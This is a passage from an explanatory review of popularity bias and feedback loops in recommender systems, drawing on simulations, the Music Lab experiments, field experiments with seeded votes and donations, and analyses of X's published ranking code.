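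The threshold given earlier for the majority's share of users, 1/(1 + s), where s is the similarity of the two groups' features, applies when both groups visit equally often. If v is the niche group's visiting rate divided by the majority's, and the features are otherwise equally strong, the threshold is

v / (s + v)

With s = 0.5, the threshold falls from 67% to 50% if niche users visit half as often as the majority. When a niche user leaves, the system has less data about the group, which makes other niche users more likely to leave.

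Under the theorem, the niche group disappears completely if three conditions hold. The two groups' average features must be similar enough for the system to confuse them (s above zero), the majority's share must exceed the threshold, and the threshold must not rise again as niche users leave. Whether it rises depends on how widely each group's features vary. If the average features point in opposite directions and keep doing so as visiting rates change, both groups stay, even if one is much larger. Both can also stay when the features are similar, but only under further conditions and for a limited range of group sizes.

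A group can leave even if it isn't a minority. In one of the paper's examples, two equally large groups both visit more often at first because the threshold starts at 53%. As their visiting rates change, the threshold falls to 49%, and one group then leaves for good. The group that left had weaker average features, so the system's best overall fit favoured the other group.

Shashidhar and colleagues also analysed about 410 million interactions on a commercial music service. Close to half of the listeners who mainly played niche music stopped using the service for at least 30 days, compared with a quarter of those who mainly played popular music. A model fitted to these data met the theorem's conditions, and the niche group left in simulation. They observed listeners leaving the service but only simulated the feedback loop. Niche listeners might also have left because the catalogue lacked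 what they wanted, which better recommendations wouldn't fix.

### Recommenders built on language models

A language model can recommend films or products using text about them, without click data from the platform. The survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf language models often show weaker popularity bias than traditional systems, but can also amplify it.

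Asking a language model to avoid popularity bias doesn't reliably work. Luo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Semantic Understanding and Popularity Bias with LLMs*, gave a language model film-viewing data and asked for ten recommendations. When they requested a diverse list, it mostly chose popular films from different genres, and its accuracy fell. When they explicitly asked it to include less popular films, it added some, but too few for users who mainly watched such films.

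Training a language model on a platform's logs gives the model another way to learn which items are popular. In *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity*, Ishihara (2026) trained Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model, to write the headline of the article a reader would open next, using about 20 million reading sessions from the Japanese news service Nikkei. Popular headlines appear many times in the training text, and language models are known to memorise repeated text.

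Ishihara then gave the model 193,815 different headlines and had it continue each one. The articles that readers most often opened next had 101,026 different headlines, but the model produced only 20,689. It reproduced frequent headlines more faithfully than rare ones, and it suggested the more faithfully reproduced headlines after a wider range of articles. The correlations were modest, between 0.20 and 0.33. In an extreme case, it suggested the same headline, about whether our decisions are really our own, after 25,840 articles (13% of the total), including one about holiday travel in China and another about job cuts at Twitter. The second half of the headline was garbled.

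The model's answer exactly matched the usual next headline only 1.3% of the time. Ishihara also always took the model's most likely answer, and a weak predictor that must give one answer tends to repeat a few defaults. A more accurate model, or one that chose from a list of current articles, might repeat itself much less. When Ishihara retrained the model on data in which no target headline appeared twice, it produced almost twice as many different headlines. But the new training set was also about a hundred times smaller, so memorisation may not explain the whole difference.

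Unlike the studies by Luo and colleagues and by Ishihara, *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) fed a model's recommendations back into its training, in a simulation with data on films, books and local businesses. It tested a language model in three roles: inventing interactions to fill gaps in the data, writing profiles of users and items, and recommending items directly. In the first two roles, the recommended items were more popular than users' real choices from the start. This wasn't so when the model recommended items directly, perhaps because 4% to 13% of the items it recommended did not exist. The gap in popularity between recommended items and real choices grew over five rounds of retraining.

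The main version of this simulation is a deliberate stress test in which users consume everything the system recommends and nothing else. A system that learns partly from choices it did not prompt has some protection from its own mistakes. When real choices made up half of the new data, the bias was weaker but still visible. In that case, the direct recommender's ability to find films that users had actually chosen rose by 24% over the five rounds, whereas in the stress test it fell by up to 6%.

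Recommenders that use language-model techniques can grow more biased over time and still be no worse than the methods they replace. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared two traditional systems with two "generative" ones, which represent each item as a short sequence of codes and predict the codes one at a time, much as a language model predicts words. Over 15 rounds of retraining on Amazon product data, the generative systems generally kept each user's recommendations broader, and different users' recommendations became alike more slowly. The generative systems' range of codes still narrowed over time.

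Codes derived from users' behaviour produced more narrowing than codes derived from the items' descriptions. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because the behavioural codes also encode items' popularity. Larger models kept recommending more of the niche items, much as longer vectors do in matrix factorisation.

The users in this simulation were up to 20,000 language models, each with a profile based on a real customer's history. In every round they had to choose one of the recommended items. If these models choose well-known products more or less often than real people do, the simulation's estimate of how quickly recommendations narrow would be wrong, even if its ranking of the four systems is correct.

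## What do experiments with people show?

In simulations, programmers decide how strongly users respond to popularity. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) studied how real people respond. They built a music site called Music Lab and recorded what 14,341 visitors chose from a menu of 48 songs.

### One market, eight histories

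The songs had to be unfamiliar, so that reputation couldn't affect the results. The researchers took a random sample of bands from a music-hosting site, dropped those that toured widely or had many page views, and showed the final list to a student-radio DJ and a music editor, who recognised none of the bands. Participants claimed to know three similar bands about as often as they claimed to know Peter on Fire, a band the researchers had made up.

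Participants saw a menu of band names and song titles. They could click a title to play the song and then download it for free. The researchers randomly put 20% of participants in an independent group, which saw only the names and titles, and 10% in each of eight "worlds". People in a world also saw how often earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. Each world started with no downloads and had about 700 participants in total.

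Salganik and colleagues ran this design twice. In the first experiment, with 7,149 people, the songs appeared in a grid, in a different random order for each person. In the second, with 7,192 people, each world listed its songs in one column from most to least downloaded, while the independent group saw a column in random order.

They measured a song's success by its share of all downloads in its world, and unpredictability by the average difference in a song's share between two worlds. For comparison, they randomly split the independent group in half 1,000 times and measured the differences between the halves. The figures below come from two later papers, Salganik and Watts (2009), *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, and Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*.

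| Measure | Random order | Sorted by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient, eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Gini coefficient, independent group | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Average difference in a song's share, between worlds | 0.8 points | 1.3 points |
| Average difference in a song's share, between halves of the independent group | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |
| Chance of playing the world's top song | about 20% | almost 50% |
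| Chance of playing a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |

With 48 songs, the average song has a 2.1% share, so a typical difference of 1.3 points between two worlds is large. The differences of 0.4 and 0.5 points within the independent group are about what chance would produce with roughly 1,000 downloads in each half.

A song's share of downloads in the independent group serves as a measure of its quality. Better songs did better on average. The best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and Watts calculated that, in the sorted experiment, a forecaster who knew every song's quality exactly would make errors only 16% smaller than someone who predicted the same share for all 48 songs.

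A single world could not have shown this. Inequality in each world stabilized well before the experiment ended, so someone who saw only one world could have mistaken luck for merit, as with a single run of the Pólya urn. Salganik and Watts compare this to arguing with a Harry Potter fan. Eight publishers rejected the first book, which might suggest that its success was partly luck, but the fan can reply that the sales prove readers wanted it. Nobody can release the book again to a public that has never heard of it. Music Lab did the equivalent with 48 songs in eight separate worlds. The songs, the starting download counts and the mix of people were the same in every world, so differences beyond sampling noise had to come from people responding to earlier downloads.

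A song's quality is easier to see when its popularity is averaged over many worlds. Songs' average ranks across the eight worlds had a correlation of 0.93 between the two experiments, even though a song's share could differ widely from one world to the next.

The comparison between random and sorted order is less reliable than the comparisons within each experiment. The two experiments ran one after the other and attracted different participants (36% female in the first, 74% in the second), and the layout changed from a grid to a column at the same time as the order. The column alone probably didn't raise inequality, because the independent group's Gini coefficient fell when the layout changed. Every sorted world was also more unequal than any unsorted one. The evidence that unpredictability increased is weaker. Salganik and Watts estimate an increase of about 50%, with a p-value of about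 0.06, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

Participants might also have discussed songs with people in other worlds, so the researchers excluded anyone who reported hearing about a particular song or band from a friend. Any remaining discussion between worlds would have made the worlds more alike and so reduced the measured unpredictability.

### The same songs with a different audience

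Most of the original participants were young Americans, who might be unusually responsive to popularity. In 2005, Salganik and Watts repeated the sorted experiment with 2,930 people, recruited mainly by emailing participants in an unrelated earlier study. The new participants were older, more often male and more international. They played twice as many songs each and rated them lower, and their preferences correlated at only 0.37 with those of the original participants.

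Success was again more unequal and less predictable in the worlds with download counts than in the independent group, but different songs did well. "Life's Mystery" by Dante had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds of the earlier sorted experiment, but it came fifth and sixth in the two worlds with the new audience.

A song's success with one audience was almost useless for predicting its success with the other. Compared with assuming that all songs had equal shares, using a song's share in one of the new worlds to predict its share in one of the old ones reduced the error by 2%, while predicting in the opposite direction increased it by 3%. Both the change in taste and the randomness within each world contributed to the poor predictions.

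Unpredictability seemed lower with the new audience. Salganik and Watts suspect this is because people who tried more songs were less likely to overlook good ones. That is plausible, but the replication had only two worlds, so there was only one pair of histories to compare.

### Did the counts or the layout matter more?

Krumme and colleagues reanalysed the original data by separating two decisions, which song to play and whether to download it after hearing it. In their model, the chance that a listener plays a particular song next is proportional to

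V × (α × A + D)

V is the attention the song's current position attracts, A is the appeal of its title, measured from plays in the independent group, and D is its number of downloads so far. Once the song is playing, the listener downloads it with a fixed probability that doesn't depend on the download count.

This is a Pólya urn with position bias added. The constant α acts like a number of starting downloads, divided among the songs according to the appeal of their titles. The best-fitting α was 900 for the random-order experiment and 200 for the sorted one. If the appeals add up to 1, then after 1,000 downloads in a world, real downloads make up 53% of the total inside the brackets for the random-order experiment and 83% for the sorted one. The model matched the results fairly well. For the sorted experiment, it produced an average Gini coefficient of 0.52, compared with 0.51 in the data.

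In their reanalysis, Krumme and colleagues conclude that popularity changed which songs people tried, but not whether they liked what they heard. MIT News reported that the order of the songs may have contributed as much to the unpredictability as the popularity information did. Alex Pentland, one of the researchers, compared the effect to a country store in 1904 putting certain goods at the front.

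Layout cannot explain the random-order experiment, however. Each person there saw the songs in a different order, so no song had a better position overall, and the worlds still diverged by more than chance would allow. Seeing the counts was enough to cause some unpredictability. (The MIT News article describes all the worlds as sorted by downloads, which was true only of the second experiment.)

In Music Lab's sorted experiment, the most downloaded song had both the highest count and the best position. No group saw the sorted order without the counts, so the results combine the effects of both. In Lerman and Hogg's experiment with science articles, participants never saw vote totals, but sorting by those totals still gave the best articles different results in two runs. Position and visible counts can therefore each make success unpredictable.

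The claim that counts don't affect the decision to download is harder to assess. The paper supports it by showing that a title's appeal was unrelated to how often listeners downloaded the song, but those listeners were in the independent group and saw no counts. A better test is to compare each song's download rate across worlds, and MIT News reports that the rate was the same in all of them. The difference was larger in the later replication, which this reanalysis did not include. People who saw counts downloaded 19% of the songs they played, compared with 14% in the independent group. The sorted list may have led them to better songs, or a high count may have made a song seem better. The overall rates cannot separate these explanations.

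The two teams also measure quality differently. Salganik and colleagues include how many people a song's title attracts, while Krumme and colleagues count only the share of listeners who download the song after hearing it. A good song with a dull title therefore scores higher on the second measure, which makes its failure easier to attribute to the market.

Krumme and colleagues also simulated what would happen if the sorted market ran for 100,000 plays instead of about 2,500. Downloads rose from 39 to 51 per 100 plays, because listeners were finding better songs. But the Gini coefficient rose to 0.69, and the average difference between worlds fell only from 1.2 points to 0.8. By this estimate, a longer run would produce better hits without making it much easier to predict which songs they would be. Matthew Salganik told MIT News that he hoped further experiments would test these predictions.

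The two readings are mostly compatible. When songs are ordered by past downloads, a song's position depends on what other people did, so the layout effect is part of the feedback loop. The reanalysis suggests that the loop mainly affects which songs people try.

### Turning the chart upside down

The eight worlds differed by chance. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) describe another Music Lab experiment, with 12,207 participants, in which they deliberately falsified the songs' popularity. After real downloads had accumulated, they inverted the chart so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular, and vice versa. Later participants added their own downloads to the false counts.

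For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered, so the inverted order did not last for the market as a whole. The inversion also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how a good item can recover. Even if many people follow the crowd, some choose what they think is best. Their choices narrow the popular item's lead, which makes it easier for the next people to choose the better item too. Analytis and colleagues' ranking model has a similar limit, where a much better item gains more clicks than its rival even from a lower position. The songs that recovered in Music Lab had the largest advantage in appeal, while songs of more ordinary appeal tended to keep the places the false chart gave them.

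### One random vote

Several researchers have tested much smaller head starts on working websites. Over five months, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor (2013) randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments on a news-discussion site similar to Reddit, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. They started some comments with one extra up-vote and some with one extra down-vote, and compared both with comments they had left alone.

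The first person to see a comment with the extra up-vote was 32% more likely to up-vote it too, according to a passage from the study quoted in the forum post *Meta*. *The Problem With Online Ratings*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that these comments' final ratings were 25% higher on average. The two percentages measure slightly different things, but comparing them gives no sign that the advantage grew far beyond its initial size.

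The extra down-vote had no such lasting effect. It made further down-votes more likely, but increased the likelihood of corrective up-votes even more. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* reports that the down-voted comments ended with slightly higher scores than untouched ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. Both kinds of false vote drew more people into voting, and users of this site generally preferred to vote up. Since only the extra up-vote had a lasting effect, the results suggest that buying votes for an item would work better on this site than buying votes against its rivals.

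The effect also depended on the topic and on whether readers regarded the comment's author as a friend or an enemy. The 25% figure is an average for one site and could be quite different where users downvote more freely.

### Donations, awards and signatures

Arnout van de Rijt, Soong Moon Kang and two colleagues (2014) gave out four other kinds of early success at random. Healy (2014), in *Success breeds success up to a point*, summarises the experiments:

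- On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, they donated to 100 of 200 new projects that had no funding.
- On the review site Epinions, they rated a random subset of 305 new reviews "very helpful". They had judged all 305 to deserve it.
- On Wikipedia, they gave an award to a random subset of 521 highly productive editors.
- On the petition site Change.org, they added 12 signatures to 100 of 200 new petitions.

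The effect was largest on Kickstarter, where other people donated to 70% of the projects that had received the researchers' money and to 39% of those that had not. On Change.org, 66% of the boosted petitions gained at least one more signature, compared with 52% of the others, according to *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014). The average difference in signatures was small and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.079).

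For *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016) wrote 400 similar petitions about economic inequality and started each with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures from real supporters. Even 59 signatures were too few to put a petition on the site's list of popular petitions, so the only advantage was the number that visitors saw. Many of the later signatures came from people who signed lots of these petitions (one person signed 321), and the effect of the starting number was clear only after the researchers excluded these repeat signers.

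| Experiment | Head start | Outcome | Without it | With it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter | One donation | Further donations | 1.11 | 2.49 | 2.2 |
| Epinions | One "very helpful" rating | Further positive ratings after 14 days | 11.4 | 14.9 | 1.3 |
| Change.org, 2014 | 12 signatures | Further signatures | 1.74 | 2.32 | 1.3 |
| Change.org, 2016 | 59 signatures instead of 5 | Further signatures, without repeat signers | 0.47 | 0.81 | 1.7 |

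The last ratio reflects a small absolute gain, about a third of a signature for 54 added ones. Van de Rijt and colleagues estimate that a petition needs about 150 added signatures to attract one more, and conclude that the number of signatures alone plays a minor role in a petition's success. They expect a stronger effect where popularity also brings exposure, or where people see that their friends have signed.

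This fits the Music Lab results, in which download counts alone had a moderate effect and counts combined with a better position had a larger one. Kickstarter is an exception, since one donation more than doubled later donations without any deliberate change in ranking. This may be because a project with no backers looks untested, unlike a petition with five signatures.

### Does the advantage grow?

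An advantage can grow in absolute terms while staying the same in proportion. If one project attracts two donations a week and another attracts one, the gap is five donations after five weeks and ten after ten, but the first project always has twice as many as the second. *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity*, a 2025 paper, describes this pattern in the four experiments from 2014, where early success multiplied the later rate of success by a factor that stayed "mostly stable over time".

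An earlier Wikipedia experiment, *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, found that editors who received an award had median productivity 60% higher than the control group's, and this difference also stayed about the same for 90 days. Twelve of them later received awards from other people, compared with two in the control group. Part of this advantage may have come from the extra work that the award encouraged, whereas a false vote for a comment cannot improve the comment.

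In the Pólya urn, a lead also stays stable on average, but a head start four times as large should have a much larger effect. The researchers found diminishing returns instead. In a second Kickstarter experiment, 32% of projects with no seeded donation attracted other donors, compared with 74% of projects given one donation of 1% of the funding goal and 87% of those given four such donations from separate donors. The difference between one and four donations was not statistically significant. However, the share of projects with other donors cannot exceed 100%, so this measure could understate the effect on the number of donations.

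The 2016 petition results allow a rough estimate of p, the exponent from the section on early leads. A lead shrinks when p is below 1. Going from 5 signatures to 59, an 11.8-fold increase, multiplied later signatures by 1.7, which corresponds to a p of about 0.2. This calculation is not in the paper, and it relies on very small averages, so it shows only the approximate scale. It covers only the effect of seeing a number. A ranking that gives popular items more exposure would raise p, perhaps by a lot.

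Van de Rijt, Kang and their colleagues conclude that this kind of advantage may not be enough by itself to produce extreme inequality between items that start out equal. Their evidence supports this for the sites they studied. Downloads were much more unequal in Music Lab's sorted worlds than in its independent group, but there too, no single song came close to getting all of them.

### Personal feeds, new arrivals and return visits

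Everyone in a Music Lab world saw the same counts and, in the sorted experiments, the same order. A personalised feed might instead show a lucky song mainly to people who resemble its first fans. One platform could then contain several "worlds", each with its own hits, and the platform's total counts would not show how much luck had shaped each group's choices. D'Ignazi and colleagues' 2025 experiment, described earlier, came closer by giving political groups separate rankings, but it used one simple popularity formula rather than a model that learns each person's tastes.

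Music Lab also used the same 48 songs throughout. After researchers inverted the chart, the best songs had time to recover because no new songs arrived to compete with them. On a news site, a story that needed weeks to recover would do so too late to reach its audience. New arrivals can also displace an item that became popular by luck, so a constant supply of content could weaken the advantage of old hits while making an unlucky start more harmful to each new item.

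Music Lab participants could take part only once, and at least half of them played no more than one song. People who return every day have more chances to discover good songs that are ranked low. This may matter, because participants in the replication played more songs and success appeared less random. But return visits also give a personalised system more data about choices that its own recommendations influenced, and Music Lab could not test the effect of this.

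Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, where advertising, critics and friends add to it. The experiments on Kickstarter, Wikipedia and the discussion site included returning users and new content, but they measured how individual items fared, not inequality across a whole site. Comparing boosted with unboosted items can also exaggerate the benefit of a boost when items compete for the same places. If a boost brings one video ten extra views and takes ten from another in the comparison group, the measured gap is 20 views, although the first video gained only ten and the total did not change.

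*Social media promotion improves job market outcomes* (2026) reports a field experiment on Twitter during the 2022–23 hiring season for economists. Promoting candidates' research papers on the site improved their results on the job market, so the effect of online exposure extended beyond the platform. If the number of jobs was fixed, some of the promoted candidates' gains came from other candidates' losses.

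## What has been found on real platforms?

Music Lab showed its visitors one measure of popularity, the number of earlier downloads. A large platform ranks items using many more inputs, most of them confidential. It can count other users' engagement directly, use it to predict what each user will do, or test an item on a small audience before deciding whether to show it to a larger one. An early lead helps an item more under some of these methods than others. The code X has published partly shows how it uses all three.

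### What X's ranking counts

*X is testing a tool* (Bell, 2026) reported in August that X was releasing more of its ranking code. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, one blogger's AI-assisted reading of the new code, describes a model that makes about 60 predictions for each viewer and post. The system multiplies the predicted probability of a like by 0.5, a reply by 5, copying the post's link by 20 and a report by −234, then adds the results. For example, if a viewer has a predicted 10% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of replying and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, these terms contribute 0.05, 0.05 and −0.023, or about 0.077 in total.

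Twitter's 2023 formula also added up weighted probabilities of user actions, according to CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. Some users misread the weights as the value of actions that had already happened, and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes (the report weight of 234 divided by the like weight of 0.5). The weight on reports is large partly because reports are rare.

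It is less clear how other people's likes affect the predictions. X says its May 2026 system fetches engagement counts for each candidate post, but doesn't explain how it uses them. It also says it has removed every hand-engineered feature. If so, no programmer wrote a rule that rewards high counts, but a trained model could have learned to reward them. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, the researcher Gregor Wiedemann calls the January 2026 release less transparent than it might seem, because a trained model now controls the selection.

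Reaching a minimum number of likes can also affect a post's ranking. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the September 2025 release of X's code, which predates the current system. That code looked up one of its scores for how well a post matched a viewer's interests only if the post had at least nine likes.

The newer code reserves a place for posts that few people have seen. In the August version, the system could lift one post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around the 15th or 16th place in a feed. In the early December version, which Mick describes in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, authors with up to 50,000 followers qualify. The system uses early likes to choose which new post to show to strangers, and the opportunity ends after two hours or 200 views. The 1st and 32nd likes each open another route to people who don't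 follow the author. Mick is an X user who reads each release with the help of a language model, so this account is weak evidence for the exact numbers.

If early likes determine which post gets promoted, chance strongly affects the outcome. Suppose one post appeals to 5% of viewers and another to 7%, and each gets 200 views. The less appealing post will get more likes about 17% of the time.

A lucky post on X can't stay on top for long, though, because the 2025 code dropped every post older than 48 hours before scoring the rest. The author may benefit for longer, since any followers gained from that post would give the next one a larger audience.

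All of these numbers describe published code, which may differ from the code X runs. In the 2025 release, all 30 ranking weights had a default value of zero, and X set the real values elsewhere. Bekavac and Mayer counted 13 places where running code depended on something X had not published, including the ranking models. They also found 36 references to missing settings in old code that the feed no longer used. An auditor who didn't check which code was still in use could have reported on rules that X had abandoned.

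The rules also change often. According to Mick, the weight on a predicted "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December, in four steps. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported that Musk said in October that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading a post.

### TikTok, YouTube and Instagram

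The other large platforms describe their rankings in words, which are even harder for outsiders to check. TikTok (2023) says it ranks videos by how likely each user is to be interested in them, and that watching a long video to the end counts for more than being in the same country as its creator. It says an account's follower count and earlier hits are not direct factors, but acknowledges that accounts with more followers are likely to get more views.

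According to Tech Brew (2020), TikTok shows a new clip to a small group of users, shows it to more people if the first group responds well, and repeats the process. This trade-press account is six years old and gives no group sizes or thresholds for a good response.

YouTube's system is mainly predictive. In *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021), the engineering executive Cristos Goodrow listed clicks, watch time, survey answers, shares, likes and dislikes as signals and described the use of collaborative filtering.

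Instagram has described all three routes. In *Instagram Ranking Explained* (2023), its head, Adam Mosseri, wrote that the Explore page predicts what each user will do with a post, partly from how many people have liked, commented on, shared or saved it, and how quickly. He added that these signals matter much more in Explore than in the main feed. In 2024 Instagram also announced staged tests for short videos, in which those that perform best with a small audience are shown to a slightly wider one, and so on.

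Early engagement probably matters most in places like Explore, where a count feeds directly into the ranking and most viewers don't follow the author. But none of these descriptions gives the weight on popularity, so nobody can use them to place a real platform on Davidson and Ye's 0-to-1 scale for the virality weight.

### Better, promoted or both

Knowing a platform's ranking rules doesn't establish why a particular item wins. A video that leads for months may be better than its rivals, the ranking may be keeping it ahead, or both. Long records of popularity don't help much in separating these explanations, since a loyal audience and a popularity signal in the ranking can both produce steady shares, as with the French news channels on YouTube discussed earlier.

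Twitter's 2023 code clearly promoted paying users. According to Bekavac and Mayer, it multiplied the scores of "Blue" subscribers' posts by four for viewers who followed them and by two for viewers who didn't. Even for viewers who didn't follow the subscriber, the post could outrank another with almost twice its predicted appeal. It would then collect more likes and seem better to anyone comparing like counts. In the 2025 release, these boosts had either been removed or were in code that no longer ran. The ranking model still took an author's paid status as an input, but its effect can't be determined from the code.

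To separate merit from promotion, researchers have to find out how the same item would have done with different exposure. They can give random items a head start, as in the donation and vote experiments in the previous section. They can also show random groups of users different rankings, as Zalando did when it corrected its ranking for position bias. Outsiders can audit a platform instead. They can create test accounts and record what the platform shows them, which may reveal a skew but not its cause. They can also look for possible causes in the code, but reading it won't show how large the effect is.

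Randomising users can understate the effects of a feedback loop because both groups normally share the same catalogue and popularity counts. If a new ranking makes a song popular in one group, the extra plays raise the song's count for the other group too, and the difference between the groups shrinks. Music Lab avoided this by giving each world its own counts. Platforms rarely do this, so most live tests measure the initial effect of a ranking and can miss much of what builds up as the loop repeats.

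### A test on more than a million shoppers

In *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (2017), Lee and Hosanagar analysed one of the largest of these tests. It ran for two weeks in August 2013 on the Canadian website of one of North America's five biggest retailers, with 1,138,238 visitors and 82,290 products. About 10% of visitors saw a panel on each product page headed "People who viewed this item also viewed", about 10% saw one headed "People who purchased this item also purchased", and the rest saw no panel. Both panels normally showed six products, chosen by collaborative filtering with no separate popularity signal.

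The researchers measured concentration across the retailer's detailed subcategories, such as speakers or desktop computers. The group without recommendations was more than six times as large as either of the others, and larger groups buy a wider range of things because they make more purchases. To make the comparison fair, the researchers drew 1,000 random samples from that group.

Both panels made views and purchases more concentrated, as measured by the Gini coefficient (p < 0.001). The effect was stronger for the panel based on purchases, perhaps because purchases are much rarer than views, so a new or obscure product has less chance to build up a record.

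| Share of all purchases | No recommendations | Panel based on purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Top subcategory | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| Top five subcategories | 10.0% | 14.5% |
| Top quarter of subcategories | 81.5% | 84.0% |
| Top half of subcategories | 96.1% | 96.8% |

The last difference is not statistically significant. Most of the change was at the top, where the leading subcategory gained 3.4 percentage points. When Lee and Hosanagar repeated the analysis for individual products, concentration rose significantly in all 16 of the retailer's main departments.

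Individual shoppers did not clearly buy a narrower range, though the test had limited power to detect this because most buyers bought only one thing. The pattern of purchases suggests how sales can become more concentrated even as individual customers buy more widely. Without recommendations, the top subcategory shared at least one buyer with 43 other subcategories. With the purchase-based panel, it shared buyers with 61. For example, if ten shoppers who each buy from a different department all added a comedy film because the panel suggested one, each would buy more widely and comedy's share of sales would rise.

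The recommendations also increased sales. Visitors who saw the purchase-based panel bought about 5% more items per person than those who saw none. Lee and Hosanagar conclude that niche products gained too, though by less than popular ones. When they added up sales starting from the least popular subcategories, the running total was higher with either panel than with none at every point, including the bottom quarter and the bottom half.

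The market shares in the table are hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Subcategories outside the top quarter had 18.5% of purchases without recommendations and 16.0% with the purchase-based panel. That is about 660 purchases per 100,000 visitors without the panel and 600 with it, so the less popular subcategories would have lost about 9% of their sales even though overall sales rose. The two analyses may have ranked or sampled the subcategories differently. Either way, the evidence that niche products lost market share is stronger than the evidence that their sales rose.

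This test remains some of the best evidence that ordinary collaborative filtering can concentrate a real market, because visitors were randomly assigned to see the panels or not. It is weaker evidence about the feedback loop. The retailer updated the recommendations every three days for two weeks, which allows only four or five rounds, and 77% of visitors saw no recommendations. If their purchases also went into the updates, most of the new data came from people the system had not influenced. A platform where everyone sees recommendations for years could become more concentrated, but this test can't show by how much.

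The test also could not show that the popular products were worse. Shoppers may have been glad to find them, in which case the concentration would not be popularity bias under the definition that requires harm.

### When personalisation spreads attention out

Holtz's *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* reports the opposite change in concentration in an experiment on Spotify with about 900,000 users in 17 countries. Some users got podcast recommendations based on their own music listening, while others got the podcasts most popular with people of a similar age and the same gender.

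Personalised recommendations increased podcast streams by about 29%. Each user's listening became about 12% less diverse, but listening across all users became about 6% more diverse because users' tastes differed more from one another.

The two results are compatible because the experiments used different baselines. The retailer compared collaborative filtering with no recommendations, while Spotify compared personalised recommendations with a popularity list. Showing the same list to everyone in a large group is already close to the most concentrated set of recommendations a platform can offer, so almost any personalisation would spread attention out. Everyone in the Spotify experiment received recommendations, so it doesn't show whether recommending podcasts at all made listening more or less concentrated.

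The podcast result is also about categories of content, so listening could spread across more of them while a single show took a larger share within each one.

The recommendations also changed what people played in parts of the app that the experiment had not altered, so even choices that look independent can reflect earlier recommendations.

### Recent experiments on X

The best-known recent tests of X's feed measured which kinds of content gain exposure, not how evenly the feed divides it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed (summarised in Nature Asia, 2026). People who moved to the algorithmic feed used X more, adopted more conservative policy priorities and were more likely to follow conservative activists. The algorithm showed more posts by activists and conservatives and fewer by traditional news outlets.

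Switching people from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had little effect on their views or on whom they followed. This is probably partly because the chronological feed still shows posts from accounts they followed after the algorithm recommended them. An account can therefore keep an advantage it gained from the ranking even after the user switches the ranking off.

Bekavac and Mayer list several earlier audits that also found skewed amplification. Twitter's own study found that the mainstream right was amplified more than the left in six of seven countries, and a randomised experiment found that engagement-based ranking amplified emotional posts hostile to the other political side. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a Stanford-led study of X found that the feed wrongly counts outrage as interest.

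A feed can tilt politically without a popularity loop. For example, a model that has learned that angry posts get replies would promote an angry post that nobody has seen yet. To test for a loop on X, researchers would have to give randomly chosen posts extra early likes and record how often the feed later showed them, or compare similar posts just above and just below a threshold such as nine likes. Only the company could easily do either at scale with complete data on which posts users were shown.

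### What a few bought likes can do

If early engagement decides which items get a larger audience, creators have a reason to buy it. Platforms don't publish their thresholds, so the following example is invented. Suppose a platform shows each new video to 100 people and, if it gets at least ten likes, shows it to 1,000 more. If each viewer has an 8% chance of liking a video, it has a 28% chance of reaching the larger audience. Buying five likes raises that chance to 91%, because the video then needs only five real ones.

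The same five likes make little difference in the next round. If the video now needs 100 likes from 1,000 viewers, they raise its chance of passing from about 1% to 5%. A buyer would have to buy more likes each round, or hope that the exposure so far had attracted enough real supporters. Fake engagement should therefore work best where the first test is small, where the platform counts total likes instead of the rate, or where a visible count persuades people by itself.

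Predictions made separately for each viewer are harder to manipulate. In X's published formula, a fake like adds nothing directly to a post's score, though it could still help the post past a threshold or enter the training data and change later predictions. To manipulate collaborative filtering, fake accounts would first have to resemble the people they want to reach, for instance by liking the same videos. The same reasoning applies to coordinated attacks such as mass reporting. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that X's formula doesn't subtract a fixed amount for each report, but that the reports could still affect moderation or training.

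Engagement from real users can also reveal little about their interest, as when a post asks everyone who agrees to reply. Mick's reading is that X now labels posts that push people to reply, share or click, and that its code describes a step that leaves predicted replies out of a labelled post's score. Mick could not confirm that this step was switched on.

### TikTok and Romania's annulled election

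Romania's 2024 presidential election shows how difficult it is to establish what effects fake accounts have. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had placed in single digits, won the first round on 24 November with about 23% of the vote. He had campaigned largely on TikTok and declared no campaign spending. On 4 December Romania's president declassified intelligence reports about the campaign, and two days later the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

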